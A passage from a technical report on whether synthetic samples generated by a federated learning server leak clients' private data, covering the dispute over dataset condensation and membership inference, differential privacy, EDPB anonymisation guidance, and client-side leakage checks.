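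Ho and colleagues' results give the claim some support, though. They ran evaluation classifiers on the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected as likenesses. One classifier still assigned 89.0% of the rejected PPA images to the target person, compared with 0.9% of random portraits. In another setup the rates were 97.6% and 0%. An image can therefore lack a person's visible features and still get that person's label from a second model trained on the same task.

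This is encouraging for validation, where the server needs clients' models to agree on a label and does not need a recognisable face. But the images came from attacks designed to produce likenesses, which they sometimes did, so a server would still have to find and remove those likenesses. The test also measured only likeness, so an image that passed it could still reveal something else, such as whether a record was in the training data.

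### The dispute over condensed data

Dong and colleagues claimed in 2022 that dataset condensation protects privacy without extra measures. They found that condensed images did not closely resemble the originals. They also ran membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive. For example, if a shop trained a model on its customers' faces, learning that a person's face was in the data would show that the person had visited the shop.

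The attackers did hardly better than chance against models trained on condensed data. Dong and colleagues also argued that any one of the $n$ original records can change the distribution of models trained on $m$ condensed samples only by an amount proportional to $m/n$. Their paper won an award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, rejected both the experiments and the theory. Their main objection concerns a comparison with a trivial method that trains on a random 1% of the real records. Dong and colleagues reported an attack advantage of 92.8% for this method, where

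$$\text{advantage} = 2 \times (\text{success rate} - 50\%).$$

But they had tested the attack on the trivial method using a small set in which half the records came from that 1%, and on condensation using the whole dataset. When Carlini and colleagues used the whole dataset for both, the attack's advantage against the trivial method fell to 1.6%. Its advantage against condensation was 1.06%, with a margin of error of 1.20 points, so the experiment did not show that condensation was any better.

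The corrected figure shows that an average can hide individual risk. The trivial method uses real records, and the people in the chosen 1% have little protection. Its average advantage is tiny only because the other 99% never affect the model. A validation set that copied a few clients' records could look just as safe by this measure.

Carlini and colleagues also built a worst case by removing all but one or two CIFAR-10 images of one class before condensation. An attacker could always tell whether the second image had been included. When the class had only one image, every condensed sample of that class was that image.

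Their criticism of the theory concerns linear features. With these, condensation only shifts the starting samples until their average matches that of the real data, so samples that start as real records hardly change. A server that starts from noise avoids this particular problem.

Carlini and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the original experiment cannot support the claim once the comparison is fair. However, both papers study samples condensed directly from real records. A federated server that matches saved models has less information, so the attack rates do not apply to it. The worst case still matters in federated learning, because a rare class may belong to a single client.

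### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces such measurements with a guarantee. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $E$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that including one record hardly changes the probability of any result. At $\varepsilon = 2$, ignoring the tiny $\delta$, a record can make a result at most 7.4 times as likely. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is almost 3,000. A stronger version of differential privacy for federated learning compares datasets that differ in all of one client's records.

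The guarantee carries over to anything computed from the private model alone. Let $A$ be the procedure that turns a model into samples, and let $A^{-1}(E)$ be all the models that lead to samples in $E$. Then

$$\Pr[A(M(D)) \in E] = \Pr[M(D) \in A^{-1}(E)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(M(D')) \in E] + \delta.$$

If $A$ is randomized, the inequality holds for each value of its random input, and therefore also on average. This property, called post-processing, means that the server can generate any number of samples with any public prior without weakening the guarantee. If the server uses a series of global models, the guarantee must cover the whole series. The guarantee does not cover samples made from clients' raw updates, because the server reads those updates before it adds any noise.

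Rejecting clients can break the privacy calculation as well. A typical method limits each client's update to length $C$, sums the updates and adds enough noise to hide a change of size $C$. But under the mean rule, one client's score can affect whether the server accepts others. If one of ten clients is a crude attacker, it can lower the mean enough for all nine honest clients to pass, when about half would otherwise fail. That one client has then changed the sum by several times $C$, more than the noise was meant to hide. A threshold fixed in advance avoids this.

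Noise also makes the samples less useful. Suppose $C = 1$, the noise added to each parameter of the sum has a standard deviation of 1, and the model has a million parameters. The noise then has a length of about 1,000. Averaging over 10 clients reduces this to about 100, but the average update can have a length of at most 1. With 1,000 clients, the noise has a length of about 1. Over many rounds, consistent changes add up and random noise partly cancels, but trajectory matching with few clients would still mostly reproduce noise.

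Model inversion is affected less directly, through the global model's lower accuracy. Carlini and colleagues compare condensation with DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which limits the effect of each example and adds noise to the gradients. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary models exceed 96% accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | ε | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
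| Condensation | 59% | No guarantee | 1.06% |
| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8% |
| DP-SGD, two earlier studies | 64% and 66% | 2 | Below 0.8% |

DP-SGD provided a privacy guarantee and better accuracy than condensation, but its accuracy was still at least 30 points below that of the best ordinary models. A global model this weak would also label generated samples less reliably.

If only one client has examples of a class, no method can produce samples that both represent that client's data well and meet a strict client-level privacy guarantee. The guarantee requires the samples to look much the same whether or not that client took part.

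### Are the samples personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the law, concluded that an AI model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The model's parameters can retain personal data even if nobody designed it to reproduce that data.

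Authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model or obtaining them through queries is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the operator or someone else is reasonably likely to use. Because the standard applies to every person, a low average attack rate would not meet it. The opinion lists differential privacy among the measures that authorities should consider.

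The EDPB also notes that extracted personal data may be inaccurate because they are inferred statistically, so data protection law may still cover an imperfect reconstruction. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one. By the same reasoning, samples that stay on the server should be easier to defend than samples sent to a committee.

New guidance is on the way. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026. They would replace guidance from 2014. According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026), a law firm's summary, data may count as anonymous if they meet three criteria:

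- They contain no unique combination of values that relates to one person.
- Nobody can reasonably link a person's record to a record in another dataset.
- They allow no specific and meaningful inference.

Data that fail a criterion need further assessment. Samples of shirts should pass easily, but a recognisable face from a one-person class probably would not.

Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) points out an exception for processors, companies that handle data on another organisation's instructions. For a processor, the test is what that other organisation can identify. If hospitals hire a company to run their federated server, the company could not call the samples anonymous if the hospitals could recognise the patients, even if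 the company itself could not.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a test to the GDPR based on each organisation's own knowledge. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, reportedly dropped the test from its version, and the outcome was still uncertain in July 2026.

### Checks before storing samples

Only the clients can compare the samples with the real data, so the server has to send them candidate samples. Each client needs some records that it never used for training. Suppose it has 500 training records and 500 unused ones from the same source. If the samples contain no copied training data, the nearest real record to a sample should be a training record about half the time. With 100 roughly independent samples, the expected number nearest to a training record is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so 65 would be strong evidence of copying.

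The client should also inspect the closest match for each sample, because one copied photograph would barely affect the total. It should measure distance in a network's features as well as in pixels, since a small shift changes most of a photograph's pixels.

This test can miss likenesses because a sample that resembles a person is also close to unused photographs of that person, so the two counts may stay equal. Classes with only one person need a separate comparison like the one Ho and colleagues used. A client could run this comparison locally with an open model to avoid sending private photographs to an outside service. One such model, Qwen2.5VL, recognised 88.5% of matching pairs and wrongly accepted 5.5% of non-matching pairs.

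A client that objects to a particular sample reveals to the server that it has a similar record. Secure aggregation can hide who objected by revealing only the number of objections. Malicious clients may object to the samples most likely to expose them, so the server should replace a rejected sample with another from the same class instead of just removing it.

Membership inference needs a rehearsal in which the tester knows the right answers. Following the protocol that Carlini and colleagues describe, the developers can

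1. take a dataset similar to the clients' and include each record with a probability of one half;
2. run the federated training and generate the samples;
3. give an attacker the samples and ask which records took part;
4. compare the guesses with the truth.

A strong attacker repeats the first two steps many times and trains a classifier on each set of samples. The attacker can then see how confident the classifiers usually are about each record when it took part and when it did not. Dong and colleagues describe such an attack, which converts the probability $p$ of the correct class into $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose this value averages 3 for participating records and 1 for the others, both with a standard deviation of 1. An observed value of 3 is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely if the record took part as if it did not.

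The developers should report how many members the attacker identifies while misclassifying very few non-members, such as one in a thousand, because an average can hide serious leaks. If an attacker identifies 10 of 1,000 records with certainty and guesses the rest, its success rate is 50.5% and its advantage is only 1%.

Researchers who attack the reconstructed samples to measure leakage should also run the same attack on the global model. By the data-processing inequality, the best possible attack on the samples cannot beat the best possible attack on the model. If the samples appear to leak more, the attack on the model was too weak.

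The rehearsal should include the clients most at risk. For example, developers can give one class to a single client, run the training with and without one of that client's records, and see whether an attacker can tell which run included the record. If so, the server should not store samples of classes held by only one client. A failed attack does not prove that storing them is safe, because a better attack might still succeed.
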